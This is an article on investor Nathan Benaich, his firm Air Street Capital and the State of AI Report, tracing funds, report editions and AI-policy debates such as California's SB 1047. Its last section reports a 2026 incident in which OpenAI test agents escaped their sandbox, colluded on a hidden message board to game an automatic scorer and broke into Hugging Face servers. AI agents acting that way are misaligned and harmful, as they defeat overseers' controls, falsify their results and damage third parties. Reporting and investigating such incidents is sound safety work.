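# Air Street Capital, Nathan Benaich and the State of AI Report

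## The investor, his firm and the first five reports, 2013 to 2022

Nathan Benaich is a venture capital investor who runs Air Street Capital, a London firm that invests only in artificial intelligence companies. He also publishes the State of AI Report, a free annual slide deck published since 2018 that covers AI research, business, politics and, in later editions, safety. He wrote the first five editions with Ian Hogarth, a start-up founder turned angel investor, someone who puts their own money into young companies. Each edition ends with predictions for the next twelve months, which the authors grade a year later.

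Benaich studied biology at Williams College and then took a PhD in cancer research at Cambridge, where he used machine learning and other computational methods. In a 2026 letter for Air Street Capital, he wrote that he began investing in 2013, when deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) was barely used outside research labs. By the time Fortune published Kahn's (2020) *Twitter and a Supercell billionaire are backing a new A.I.-focused venture capital*, he had worked for Playfair in London and Point Nine Capital in Berlin. He had also put seed money into Mapillary, a Swedish company that made maps from street photographs, which Facebook bought in June 2020.

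Benaich also built a network alongside his investing. His London.AI meetups are for AI practitioners from companies and universities. The Research and Applied AI Summit (RAAIS) has run since 2017, and a foundation of the same name funds open-source AI projects. He also writes a monthly newsletter, Guide to AI. The network is useful to him because, as he told Kahn, he sometimes starts talking to academics when they are only beginning to think about founding a company.

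### The funds and what they buy

A venture fund is a pool of money with a fixed life, usually about ten years. Outside investors, known as limited partners, commit the money. A general partner picks start-ups, buys shares in them and waits for the companies to be bought by larger ones or listed on a stock market. The limited partners then get their money back plus most of the profit. The general partner keeps the rest of the profit, commonly a fifth, and also charges a yearly fee. Most start-ups return little, so a fund's result tends to depend on a few very large successes.

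Benaich is a solo general partner, so he alone decides what the fund buys. At most firms, several general partners discuss a deal before the firm commits. He can commit faster than a committee and back more unusual companies, but no partner can outvote him if he chooses a bad investment.

Air Street dates its founding to 2019, although Benaich's biography in the first State of AI deck, from June 2018, already describes him as investing through "his new firm". Kahn reported in October 2020 that the firm's first fund had closed at $17 million, with money from Twitter, Ilkka Paananen of the games company Supercell, and Jeff Dean, then a senior vice president at Google. Later accounts put the fund at $27 million, probably because more money came in afterwards. Benaich told Kahn that he planned 20 to 25 investments averaging about $700,000, or $14 million to $17.5 million in total, which suggests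 he was planning around $17 million that autumn.

Fund II raised $121 million. Fund III, which Air Street announced in March 2026, raised $232,323,232, almost fourteen times the 2020 figure. Its limited partners include American university endowments, foundations and hospitals. The firm describes itself as the largest solo-GP venture firm in Europe, and trade press articles such as Tech.eu's *Nathan Benaich's Air Street raises $232M Fund III* repeated the description.

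The thesis has stayed much the same. "Generalism for technical fields like machine learning is dead," Benaich told Kahn. He argued that investors who covered all of technology could not judge a very young AI company, because nobody had yet settled what a good one looked like. Air Street therefore backs only companies it calls "AI-first". The test on its website is whether customers would stop using the product if the AI were removed. In 2020 that test would have excluded most software start-ups, but it probably excludes far fewer now.

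The cheques have grown with the funds. From Fund III Air Street will put $500,000 to $15 million into early rounds, and up to $25 million into a small number of more mature companies. Among its main holdings are:

- Synthesia, which makes AI video for businesses and has more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue;
- Black Forest Labs, whose image models developers can download;
- Poolside, which trains its own models for companies and governments;
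- Profluent, which designs gene editors with AI;
- Wayve, which builds driving software;
- Crusoe and Lambda, which supply computing power;
- Delian Alliance Industries, which makes autonomous defence systems.

The exits include Graphcore, a British chip designer bought by SoftBank, and Allcyte, an Austrian cancer-drug company bought by Exscientia. Air Street counts more than 60 companies in all. Its 2026 letter lists exits without prices, and the holdings it describes go back to Benaich's own angel investments, so it doesn't show how well any one fund has done.

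Benaich's project Spinout.fyi aims to change policy on companies that researchers start from their university work. The university usually owns the patents and takes shares in the new company in return for the right to use them. Benaich argues that universities take too much. A founder who gives away a large stake at the start has less to offer employees and later investors, and may decide not to start the company at all. Spinout.fyi gathered data on these deals to support the case for change. Air Street wrote in 2026 that the UK government had accepted key reforms it had proposed. Tech.eu restated this as the government having adopted the reforms, but Air Street claimed only that the government had accepted them, which does not mean that universities have changed their terms. Seed investors also stand to gain from the change, since a smaller university stake leaves more of the company for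 everyone else.

### How the report is made

In *State of AI*, Benaich and Hogarth (2018) thanked Mary Meeker for the inspiration. Meeker is an American investor whose yearly slides on internet trends were then well known in the technology business. The State of AI Report is also a yearly slide deck. A typical slide has a headline that states a finding, a chart or picture, and a few bullet points. Anyone can read the deck in a browser. A Creative Commons licence lets people copy and adapt it, even commercially, if they credit the source.

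The first edition had sections on research, talent, industry and politics, followed by eight predictions. The second added a section on China. The 2022 edition dropped the talent section and added one on safety. The 2020 deck had 177 slides and the 2021 deck had 188, but the 2022 deck had a little over 110.

Few people work on the *State of AI Report*. Othmane Sebbouh, a doctoral student in Paris, was the research assistant in 2021 and 2022, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, a doctoral student at Cambridge, joined in 2022 to help with safety in particular. Benaich advertised on the report's online reference page for an assistant for the 2026 edition, offering up to $3,000 for about 30 days' work that included fact-checking and coordinating peer review. Outside reviewers read the deck before it appears. In 2020 they included Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, and Jack Clark, then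 policy director at OpenAI. The reviewers know the field well, and some work for organisations the report covers. The authors also own shares in companies they write about, and they declare these holdings on a slide at the back.

From the start, Benaich and Hogarth have described the deck as a compilation of "the most interesting things we've seen". They follow no sampling rule, so a topic's absence from an edition shows only that it did not catch their attention that year.

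### The editions of 2018 to 2022

Much of the research section in the first deck, from June 2018, covered chips and computer vision. One example was transfer learning, in which engineers adapt a model trained for one task to perform another. Researchers had retrained a Google image-recognition network on 129,450 clinical images, and it outperformed 21 Stanford dermatologists at detecting dangerous skin lesions. In the talent section, which focused on scarcity, Benaich and Hogarth cited an estimate by the company Element AI that there were 22,000 AI researchers and engineers with PhDs. They also reported that 6.3% of the papers at a leading 2017 conference had an author from Google or its subsidiary DeepMind.

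A year later, language had become a leading topic. Benaich and Hogarth (2019), in *State of AI Report 2019*, described how developers could now train a model on a large body of unlabelled text and then adapt it to many tasks. They also reported that OpenAI Five, a system that played the strategy game Dota 2, won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games in an event with some 15,000 players. In the China section, they qualified the usual counts of patent filings by pointing out that holders had abandoned 91% of five-year-old Chinese design patents.

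Hogarth and Benaich's *State of AI Report* (2020) cited an expert guess that it cost $10 million to train GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It also found that only 15% of AI papers came with published code, a share that had hardly changed since 2016. OpenAI and DeepMind were among the organisations that did not publish all of their code.

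By October 2021 the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, had spread from text to images, speech and proteins. In *State of AI Report*, Hogarth and Benaich (2021) counted 182 private AI companies worth over $1 billion each, with a combined value of $1.3 trillion. They reported that 88% of top AI academics had received funding from big technology companies. They wrote that AI had become "literally an arms race" because armies had begun to use autonomous weapons in battle.

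The fifth edition came out on 11 October 2022, seven weeks before ChatGPT. Image generators were the year's main AI news, and small new labs had made some of the best. Stability AI had trained its model for less than $600,000. In *Welcome to State of AI Report 2022*, Benaich and Hogarth (2022) saw this as a fundamental shift away from the large labs, but noted that almost everyone still depended on NVIDIA's chips. Their point about chips has held up better than their point about labs. Within a year, Benaich's top story was the dominance of GPT-4, a closed model from OpenAI.

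### Safety moves up the deck

The 2018 report covered safety mostly in terms of attacks that fool computer vision models. Benaich and Hogarth showed how a faint pattern of noise, invisible to a person, made a model mistake a panda for a gibbon, and how a similar attack stopped a model from detecting pedestrians at a crossing. They worried about self-driving cars. The idea that AI might endanger people in general came up in a poll of American internet users, among slides on jobs and privacy.

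The next two editions covered harms already happening and who should oversee AI companies. One of the six predictions in the 2019 report was that a major AI company would substantially change how it governed itself. The politics section of the 2020 report covered two men whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested after faulty facial recognition matches, and new ethics rules at two research conferences. That year's executive summary mentions ethical risks but not alignment, the problem of making sure that increasingly powerful AI systems have goals that match humanity's.

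The State of AI Report first covered alignment in 2021, in five slides of its politics section. Hogarth and Benaich began with a forecasting model by Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Her median estimate for when someone would be able and willing to train an AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution was 2052. They then cited a survey of 524 machine learning researchers, 68% of whom wanted safety to have a higher priority, up from 49% in a 2016 survey. Given that such systems might be 30 years away, they asked whether enough people were working on the problem, and counted those who were.

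A year later Hogarth and Benaich (2022), in *State of AI Report*, gave safety its own section of twelve slides, about a tenth of the deck. They defined the term more narrowly than most people would, as the study and reduction of "catastrophic risks which future AI could pose to humanity", which excludes bias and wrongful arrests. Much of the section explains research. One slide covers reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and developers use the rankings to train it. Another describes an agent trained to reach a coin that always lay at the end of a video game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still played well but ran past the coin to the end of the level, because it had learned the wrong goal.

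The authors also updated their headcount. It needs more care than any other figure from these years because they gave four versions of it in two years.

| Where it appears | Figure | Work counted | Employers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 deck, alignment slide | fewer than 100 | long-term alignment research | 7 leading organisations, companies and universities together |
| 2021 deck, executive summary | fewer than 50 | AI safety, full-time | "major AI labs" |
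| 2022 deck, safety section | about 300 | AI safety, full-time | no limit stated |
| 2022 launch letter | about 300 | AI safety | large AI labs |

The two figures for 2021 are compatible if the smaller one covers only companies, though the authors did not say so. They did say they had left out safety work on nearer-term problems. A count of seven leading organisations would presumably also miss small groups such as the ten-person Redwood Research, which they praised two slides later.

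The figure for 2022 is less clear. The slide gives 300 as the number of people working full-time on AI safety, beside text about new non-profits, courses and scholarships. The launch letter describes the same 300 as working "at large AI labs" and compares them with the previous year's "under 100", which makes it look as if the labs had tripled their safety staff in a year. If the slide is right, though, the earlier figure covers seven organisations and the later one covers the whole field. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a survey of alignment groups from about the same time, also suggests this. It put Anthropic, a lab founded in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose, at roughly 35 technical staff, and the Alignment Research Center at three researchers. With numbers that small, 300 is believable for the whole field but looks high for the large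 labs alone. The safety field surely grew between the two editions, but these counts cannot show by how much. The report's website still places all 300 at the large labs.

Safety funding was similarly hard to classify. Hogarth and Benaich counted everything Anthropic had raised as safety money, and still found that the total was less than DeepMind's 2018 running costs. Anthropic was also training its own large language models, so a stricter count would have widened the gap. Hogarth was one of Anthropic's angel investors. Some of the philanthropic money came from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation, a month before his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed.

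By then Benaich and Hogarth were arguing for AI safety as well as reporting on it. In Air Street Press' *State of AI newsletter November 2022* (2022), Benaich told subscribers that the two had been speaking to Bloomberg about its importance. Two of the nine predictions in the 2022 deck were about safety. One was that alignment organisations would receive more than $100 million within a year. The other was that an elected politician in Britain, America or the EU would back a proposal to regulate the labs building human-level AI as governments regulate labs that handle dangerous germs. The 2022 report was the last edition Hogarth co-wrote before he moved into government.

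## The argument over extinction risk and AI law, 2023 to early 2025

In April 2023 Ian Hogarth argued in the Financial Times that the race to build "God-like AI" had to slow down. Two months later the British government made him chair of its new Frontier AI Taskforce, and he stopped writing the State of AI Report. The sixth edition, *State of AI Report 2023*, came out under Benaich's name on 12 October. Benaich (2023) wrote that safety had "shed its status as the unloved cousin of the AI research world", but that the burst of government activity hid deep divisions among researchers and had brought little progress on global rules.

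In November 2023 the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Its mission, according to the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute tests advanced models and does safety research, but it is not a regulator and has no say over what companies release. Hogarth still chairs it. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, reports that he sold his stake in Anthropic after joining the government, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it was heading for a valuation of $900 billion. Benaich remained an investor, and in autumn 2023 Air Street led a €6 million round in Lambda Automata, a defence company.

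At first the two men seem to have differed less in their opinions than in their jobs. On 5 November 2023 Benaich and two colleagues, Alex Chalmers and Corina Gurau, signed a newsletter about the world's first AI Safety Summit, which Britain had just held at Bletchley Park. They called the summit "a powerful sign of the UK's convening power" (Air Street Press, 2023). They also reported, without endorsing it, a complaint from start-up founders that the government's focus on safety was a distraction from using the technology. The three had their own doubts about compute thresholds, which are rules that apply once a chip or a training run passes a set amount of computing power. NVIDIA had recently designed two chips for China that fell just below an American export limit, and the three expected companies to find similar ways around limits on training, leaving regulators in "permanent catch-up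 mode".

Chalmers had a large part in this writing. Benaich thanked him for his work on the 2023 edition and shared bylines with him in the *Guide to AI* newsletter until February 2025, then signed alone from March. Air Street's two main essays on AI risk from these years use "we" for the firm, so they count as its position, whoever drafted them.

### The case against California's bill

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of very large models to write and follow a safety protocol, test whether a model could help cause mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and keep the ability to shut it down. One sponsor was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that had organised a 2023 statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Benaich's firm argued in Air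 Street Press' *California’s AI bill was an avoidable disaster* that the bill was badly drafted and would raise costs, concentrate the industry and damage open-source research. Air Street quoted a version that Wiener amended on 5 June 2024, so part of its criticism concerns wording that the final bill did not contain.

The clearest example is the definition of which models the law would cover. The early text covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much computing power in 2024. Air Street pointed out that using more computing power doesn't guarantee better performance. If a company used 10^26 operations badly and got a mediocre model, smaller and cheaper models that matched it might also fall under the law. Air Street imagined a large company doing this on purpose to burden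 its competitors.

This was a real flaw, and Wiener removed it. The June text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) has no performance clause and adds a second condition, that the computing power cost more than $100 million. A training run of 10^26 operations costs that much when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. If the price halves, a developer has to use twice as many operations before the law applies. The amended threshold would therefore have risen as computing got cheaper, whereas critics had feared that the old one would catch ever smaller models. thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thought the change went too far and wrote that it "severely weakens" the bill.

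The legislature's staff gave some support to Air Street's more general point that computing power is a poor measure of danger. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, they noted that the most advanced models then available had used roughly a tenth of the threshold. They accepted that a model of that size might one day cause a catastrophe, and that models ten times larger might be harmless. Their remedy was to let a new state body revise the threshold from 2027, though it could not change the $100 million condition.

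Air Street also objected that developers would be responsible when other people misused their models. Under the committee's version, a first violation could cost a developer up to 10% of what it had spent on building the model, leaving out labour, and later ones up to 30%. The California Chamber of Commerce made the same objection and wanted liability to rest with the user who meant to do harm. The amendments of August 2024 narrowed the developer's exposure a good deal. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, set out the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund:

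- The state could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in American negligence law, where earlier drafts had asked for "reasonable assurance".
- A developer was responsible only for harm that its model had caused or "materially enabled". If an attacker could have built an equally dangerous model from scratch just as easily, the original developer would not be liable.

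Wiener also dropped the criminal penalties for perjury. He said the changes met the "core concerns" of industry leaders, though not every request, in a statement quoted in THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). By design, a careless developer could still have had to pay for a stranger's crime, so people who think only the criminal should pay had good reason to keep opposing the bill.

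The essay's complaint about proving negatives is weaker. Air Street wrote that developers would have to show there was no way a model could make $500 million of damage easier, a test that "search engines and many well-stocked libraries would struggle to meet". An early draft did call for developers to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a dangerous capability, which is close to proving a negative. But the definition of that capability already excluded harms that were about as easy to cause without the model, so information available in a library would not have counted. The June text replaced the phrase with "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

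Another part of the bill did require something impossible. Developers could claim an exemption for a harmless model, but only before training it, when there was nothing to test. The committee agreed with the Chamber of Commerce about this and removed the exemption.

### Open-weight models

Air Street cared most about open-source AI, particularly open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In the 2023 edition, Benaich described Meta as the champion of "open(ish)" AI while other labs were publishing less and less. In its launch letter for the 2024 edition, Air Street Press (2024) reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was competitive with the best closed models. The firm also has a financial interest in the issue through its holding in Black Forest Labs.

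Some of the alarm about the bill was unfounded. The committee limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, so not every downloaded model would need a built-in off switch, as critics had feared. Under the August amendments, anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) would have no duties. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* noted that the bill would not have applied to the Llama models Meta released in July 2024.

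The difficulty was with future, larger models. In the June version, the original developer stayed responsible for modified copies until someone had fine-tuned them with 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the original threshold. The committee doubted that any developer could give such a broad guarantee. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), and OpenAI's advice that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth as many. Someone else could remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the fine-tuning that would have made them legally responsible for it.

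The change to "reasonable care" made this duty easier to meet, but a developer that publishes a model's parameters still can't take them back. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reported opposing conclusions from this. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that the bill would "shackle open-source development". Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, supported it because the harm from an open model might be irreversible. A law meant to prevent catastrophic misuse will burden open models more, and whether it should depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which Air Street's essay does little to answer.

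### Advice to the bill's opponents

More than half of the essay is about why opponents of such laws kept losing. Air Street thought these opponents relied too much on "regulatory capture", the theory that big technology companies were stoking fear to win rules that only they could afford to follow. It argued that these companies had mostly failed to shape the laws that bound them, such as Europe's data protection rules, and had not lobbied for SB 1047. Air Street also thought the theory took too long to explain and implied that officials were dupes.

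Air Street was only slightly less critical of the argument that governments should regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself, which the Chamber of Commerce made in its letter against the bill. Governments already regulate radio frequencies, combustion engines and encryption standards as technologies.

In the essay, Air Street also criticized opponents of regulation on X, who it said mostly talked to each other and answered scientific-looking papers with memes. Fortune (2024) found a similar mood around the bill. Wiener complained of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements" by the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, and said he had not realized how toxic the division was. Air Street advised its allies to answer the other side's best arguments, propose alternatives, and collect evidence from founders, as it had done with Spinout.fyi. It pointed to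 Mistral, a French AI company whose lobbying had softened the EU's rules for open models.

This is sensible advice, but Air Street did not entirely follow it. It told readers to stop discussing safety advocates' motives after accusing them of "sleight of hand" and of hoping that "an uninformed audience" would not notice. It suggested clarifying liability and building up regulators' expertise, but did not say how it would rewrite the bill.

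The California Legislature passed SB 1047 on 28 and 29 August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, so the side that Air Street had described as outclassed won. By then the bill's opponents included Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi, and the opposition plainly extended beyond X. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be as dangerous. His objection is close to Air Street's complaint about computing power, though it could equally support a broader law.

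Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025, and Newsom signed it that September. It relies mainly on disclosure, requiring large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill explained that developers would have to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but would not have to keep that ability. The committee also added an annual revenue threshold of $100 million to spare smaller start-ups, which the final law raised to $500 million. SB 53 therefore avoids most of what Air Street had objected to in SB 1047.

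### Whether the risk had fallen or only the alarm

*State of AI Report 2024* (Benaich, 2024) reported that talk of existential risk had "cooled off", especially after OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove its chief executive in November 2023. Even so, the report's safety research section was its longest yet. *Vibe shifts*, an Air Street Press essay from the weeks before Donald Trump's second inauguration, asks in its subtitle whether AI is still an existential risk, but much of the text explains why people had stopped talking about it.

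Some of its premises do bear on the danger. Air Street wrote that many of the eye-catching attacks in the 2024 report were convoluted and would be hard to repeat outside a laboratory. But its own launch letter two or three months earlier had said that jailbreakers, who trick models into ignoring their safeguards, made "relatively short work" of the latest defences. The difficulty of some attacks is not very reassuring when others are easy.

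Air Street also called AI biorisk, the use of AI to make biological weapons, "more hypothetical than real", a case it had made in a longer essay in late 2024. Anthropic had reported in 2023 that language models could help an attacker do things that the internet alone would not allow, but it never published the study. OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, looked for such an effect and did not find one. Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk* quotes RAND's finding of "no statistically significant difference" between attack plans that people wrote with and without a language model's help. Air Street Press argued that the hard part is the laboratory work. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a trained biologist, land and fermenters, and still failed to make a working biological weapon.

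Air Street was more worried in the longer essay than the phrase "more hypothetical than real" suggests. It thought specialised protein-design models might be more dangerous than chatbots, especially if states such as North Korea used them. Such models can be small, so a law based on computing power could easily fail to cover them. The largest version of one, ESM3, had 98 billion parameters but only slightly outperformed an older model with 650 million on some tasks. Air Street also found little sign that governments took biosecurity seriously, and noted that Britain had closed a successful wastewater monitoring system to save money. It still saw no reason to slow AI research in biology, a field in which it has invested heavily.

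*Vibe shifts* leaves most of this out. The evidence was also thin on both sides. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review from December 2024, described the existing studies as "nascent, often speculative in nature", or limited in their methods. That is a good reason to distrust confident warnings, but it also means that a study finding no effect from 2023 models is weak evidence about later ones. Anthropic was predicting serious misuse in perhaps one to three years.

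The premise about AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, was that they were "too brittle" for sophisticated crime. This was a fair description of the technology at the time, but it soon became outdated. It is also the only premise that comes close to addressing loss of control, which is half of what people usually mean by existential risk. The others concern people misusing AI.

Air Street added that many "breathless predictions" had not come true. For instance, deepfakes had not wrecked any major election. But not everyone who worried about extinction expected it by 2024. The forecast in the 2021 deck had a median date of 2052, so three quiet years are hardly evidence against it.

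The rest of the essay is about commerce and politics. AI companies needed revenue, and California had shown them what strict safety laws might cost. Trump's return made it awkward to seem opposed to faster American progress. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic opened their models to military use, and Anthropic's chief executive, who had warned Congress about biological weapons in 2023, published a long optimistic manifesto in 2024. These pressures help explain why executives said less about extinction, but they could have had the same effect even if the danger were growing. Air Street partly concedes this near the end, writing that "the narrative doesn't determine reality".

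### Safety institutes, summits and the EU

*Vibe shifts* also argued that governments had acted. Air Street called Britain's institute "genuinely world-leading" and noted that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI let it or its American counterpart test their most powerful models before release. The institute was the main institution to come out of the same fears as SB 1047, which Air Street had fought. Admiring the institute was consistent with opposing the bill, since the institute tests models and advises governments but can't block a release or fine anyone.

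Benaich noted in the 2024 edition that safety institutes had no guaranteed access to the models they wanted to test. Ilott and Leung reported in *Our First Year* that the British institute had evaluated 16 models, and stressed that it never certified a model as safe. Some of its experiments compare how well people complete potentially harmful tasks with and without AI. This is close to the evidence on biological weapons that Air Street had asked for, but the institute keeps sensitive results private. That secrecy may partly explain why Air Street wrote that it knew of no public research showing a serious risk.

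In February 2025 the government renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* quoted the official explanation that the new name reflected a focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

Benaich grew less enthusiastic about summits. At Bletchley, 28 governments including China had signed a declaration on AI risk, and the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* recorded that eight leading labs had agreed to give several governments early access to their models. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to identify and manage severe risks. That October, Benaich wrote that the boom in summits and pacts had "failed to paper over significant disagreements". The Paris summit of February 2025 supported his view. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*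 counted 61 countries and regional blocs behind the final declaration, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain complained partly that the text did too little on national security. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* accused the organisers of turning to "boosterism".

Air Street had doubted the EU's AI Act from the start. In the November 2023 newsletter, Benaich, Chalmers and Gurau questioned whether a single law could keep up with a technology that might change course. By October 2024 Benaich saw "buyers' remorse" in Europe, and the launch letter blamed regulation for late or cancelled products, such as Anthropic's Claude, which didn't reach Europe until May 2024. The delay of an American chatbot inconveniences European users, but it doesn't show that the Act held back European start-ups. A commentary in Fortune (2025) called that idea a "red herring". It argued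 that the rules for general-purpose models fall mostly on large companies such as Meta and Google, and that start-ups suffer more from ordinary red tape across the single market.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Benaich was right that support for the timetable was weakening, but European start-ups have not yet had to work under the high-risk rules, so the cost to them is still unknown.

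## Working agents, attacks on real systems and sovereign AI, 2025 and 2026

The eighth edition, published on 9 October 2025, focused mainly on reasoning models, which work through a problem in several steps before they answer. Benaich (2025) wrote in *State of AI Report 2025* that OpenAI still had a narrow lead, but that the Chinese model families DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi had become credible open-weight alternatives for reasoning and coding. Maths and programming suited the new training methods because a computer can often check an answer and reward the model for getting it right. Benaich cautioned that these methods didn't automatically extend to questions where people disagree about what makes a good answer.

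Electricity had become a limit on growth. Plans for Stargate, a data-centre programme for OpenAI, called for spending $500 billion over four years on 10 gigawatts of capacity. This would require new power supplies, financing and local support as well as chips. Benaich reported that projects worth $64 billion had been delayed or refused amid local opposition, but noted that the delayed ones might still go ahead.

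The safety section dealt mostly with experiments. Researchers had tested whether a model could hide an unwanted action, whether people could monitor its reasoning, and whether an outsider could manipulate an agent connected to other software. Elsewhere in the edition, Benaich noted that each service connected to an agent gives it another possible way to act.

### Who answered the survey

The 2025 edition also included the report's first survey of people who use AI. About 95% of respondents used it at work or at home, 76% paid for at least one AI service themselves, and 92% said AI had made them more productive. Outlook Business' *More than 95% Working Professionals in US, UK & EU Use AI* reported 1,183 participants, over 90% of them highly educated.

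The survey's respondents chose to take part. Air Street Press (2025) invited its newsletter readers to respond and asked them to pass the survey on to "friends and colleagues working with AI". Benaich (2025) posted *State of AI Report survey* on Product Hunt, a website where people launch new software, and appealed to anyone who is "using or is interested in trying AI products". Someone who never used AI was unlikely to see either invitation and had little reason to accept, so the 95% mostly reflects where Air Street recruited respondents.

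Benaich states on his page about the edition that the survey gives no adoption rate for the general population, but Outlook Business applied the figure to working professionals across three regions. Dubach (2025), in *The State of AI Report 2025*, called the results "heavily skewed". A reader of Air Street Press (2025) objected that the questions broke the normal rules for questionnaires. The team replied that it had wanted an informal snapshot of the community, and asked for suggestions for the next version. The answers may still be useful for comparisons within the group, which show, for example, that most teams buy access to models and few build their own.

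### What the Compute Index counts

Air Street has published its Compute Index since 2022 with Zeta Alpha, a company that indexes research papers. One half counts open AI papers that name the chips their authors used. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), the July update, used counts up to 1 June to project 49,339 such mentions for the year. NVIDIA had 44,715 of them, or about 91%, while Apple had 998 and AMD, which competes with NVIDIA in data-centre chips, had 472. Air Street thought the Apple figure probably came from people running models on their own Macs.

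This is decent evidence of what researchers who publish are using, but poor evidence of what the frontier labs use, because the labs publish less of their best work and papers written with a rented model often don't mention a chip. Air Street acknowledges both problems. Mentions of Google's own chips fell 7%, even though Google is one of the leading developers.

The other half counts NVIDIA chips in large clusters. Its most useful feature is that it separates chips in operation from those that companies are installing or have only announced. In July, the index counted about 100,000 Grace-Blackwell chips in operation, 309,000 being installed and 1.66 million announced, so less than 5% of the total was running.

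The counts for national supercomputers are exact, but those for private clusters are estimates and can change sharply in three months. In July, Air Street listed Colossus 2, a cluster built by Elon Musk's xAI, at roughly 110,000 chips still being installed. State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* (2026), compiled in October, lists 550,000 in operation, based on a post by Musk on X. That one post added more than five times the July total for the whole world. Air Street also moved Mistral's French cluster of 13,800 chips from "live" back to "installing" because it could not confirm that the cluster was running. The index shows roughly how large the biggest clusters are and how much of the boom is still only planned, but its quarterly changes partly reflect what companies choose to disclose.

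### The numbers in the 2026 edition

By the time the ninth edition came out on 8 October 2026, AI agents were doing a good deal of paid work, including some of the work of building AI. Benaich (2026) reported in *State of AI Report 2026* that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's measured model research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The figure comes from Anthropic's internal index, and its researchers still set the tasks and supervised the work. The index measures Claude's share of the work rather than its speed, though Anthropic reports separately that its research is getting faster. Benaich added that nobody had yet demonstrated sustained improvement without people.

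He put the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion by late summer, up from about $30 billion at the start of the year. The $105 billion is the sum of their reported run rates, which scale up revenue from a recent short period to a full year. Because sales more than tripled in eight months, it is far higher than what the companies will take in during the year.

Four American cloud companies plan a combined $733 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to their guidance to investors, but they may not be able to build everything they have planned. Benaich cited a Gallup survey from March in which 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear plant. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted at least 45 projects, worth nearly $68 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter.

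Benaich cited nine solutions to mathematical problems, four by AI alone and five by people and AI together, from a collection kept by the research group Epoch AI. He also wrote that better predictions of how molecules interact were helping researchers choose better designs for laboratory testing, and gave Profluent, one of his own holdings, as an example.

Progress in medicine is slower. Phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually come before approval, were recruiting patients for two drugs from companies that design medicines with AI. Generate:Biomedicines' drug is for severe asthma, and Insilico's is for a scarring disease of the lungs. A third drug, from Enveda, in which Benaich is an investor, was entering Phase 2. This does not yet show that AI finds better drugs, and Benaich wrote that the trials would determine whether these were safe and effective.

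### The attack on Hugging Face

Most of the safety section covered a break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, with fewer safeguards than it puts on its public products. The models ran as many separate agents, which should have had no internet access and no contact with each other. The agents found ways to get both, then broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 production servers, reached passwords and internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

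OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood, wrote that about 1,200 agents had used an unapproved message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept answers they hadn't earned. They were not looking for the answers, which they had found a way to produce within hours, as Forlini (2026) explained in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's version of the scorer never made the check the agents were trying to get past, so the attack did nothing for their scores.

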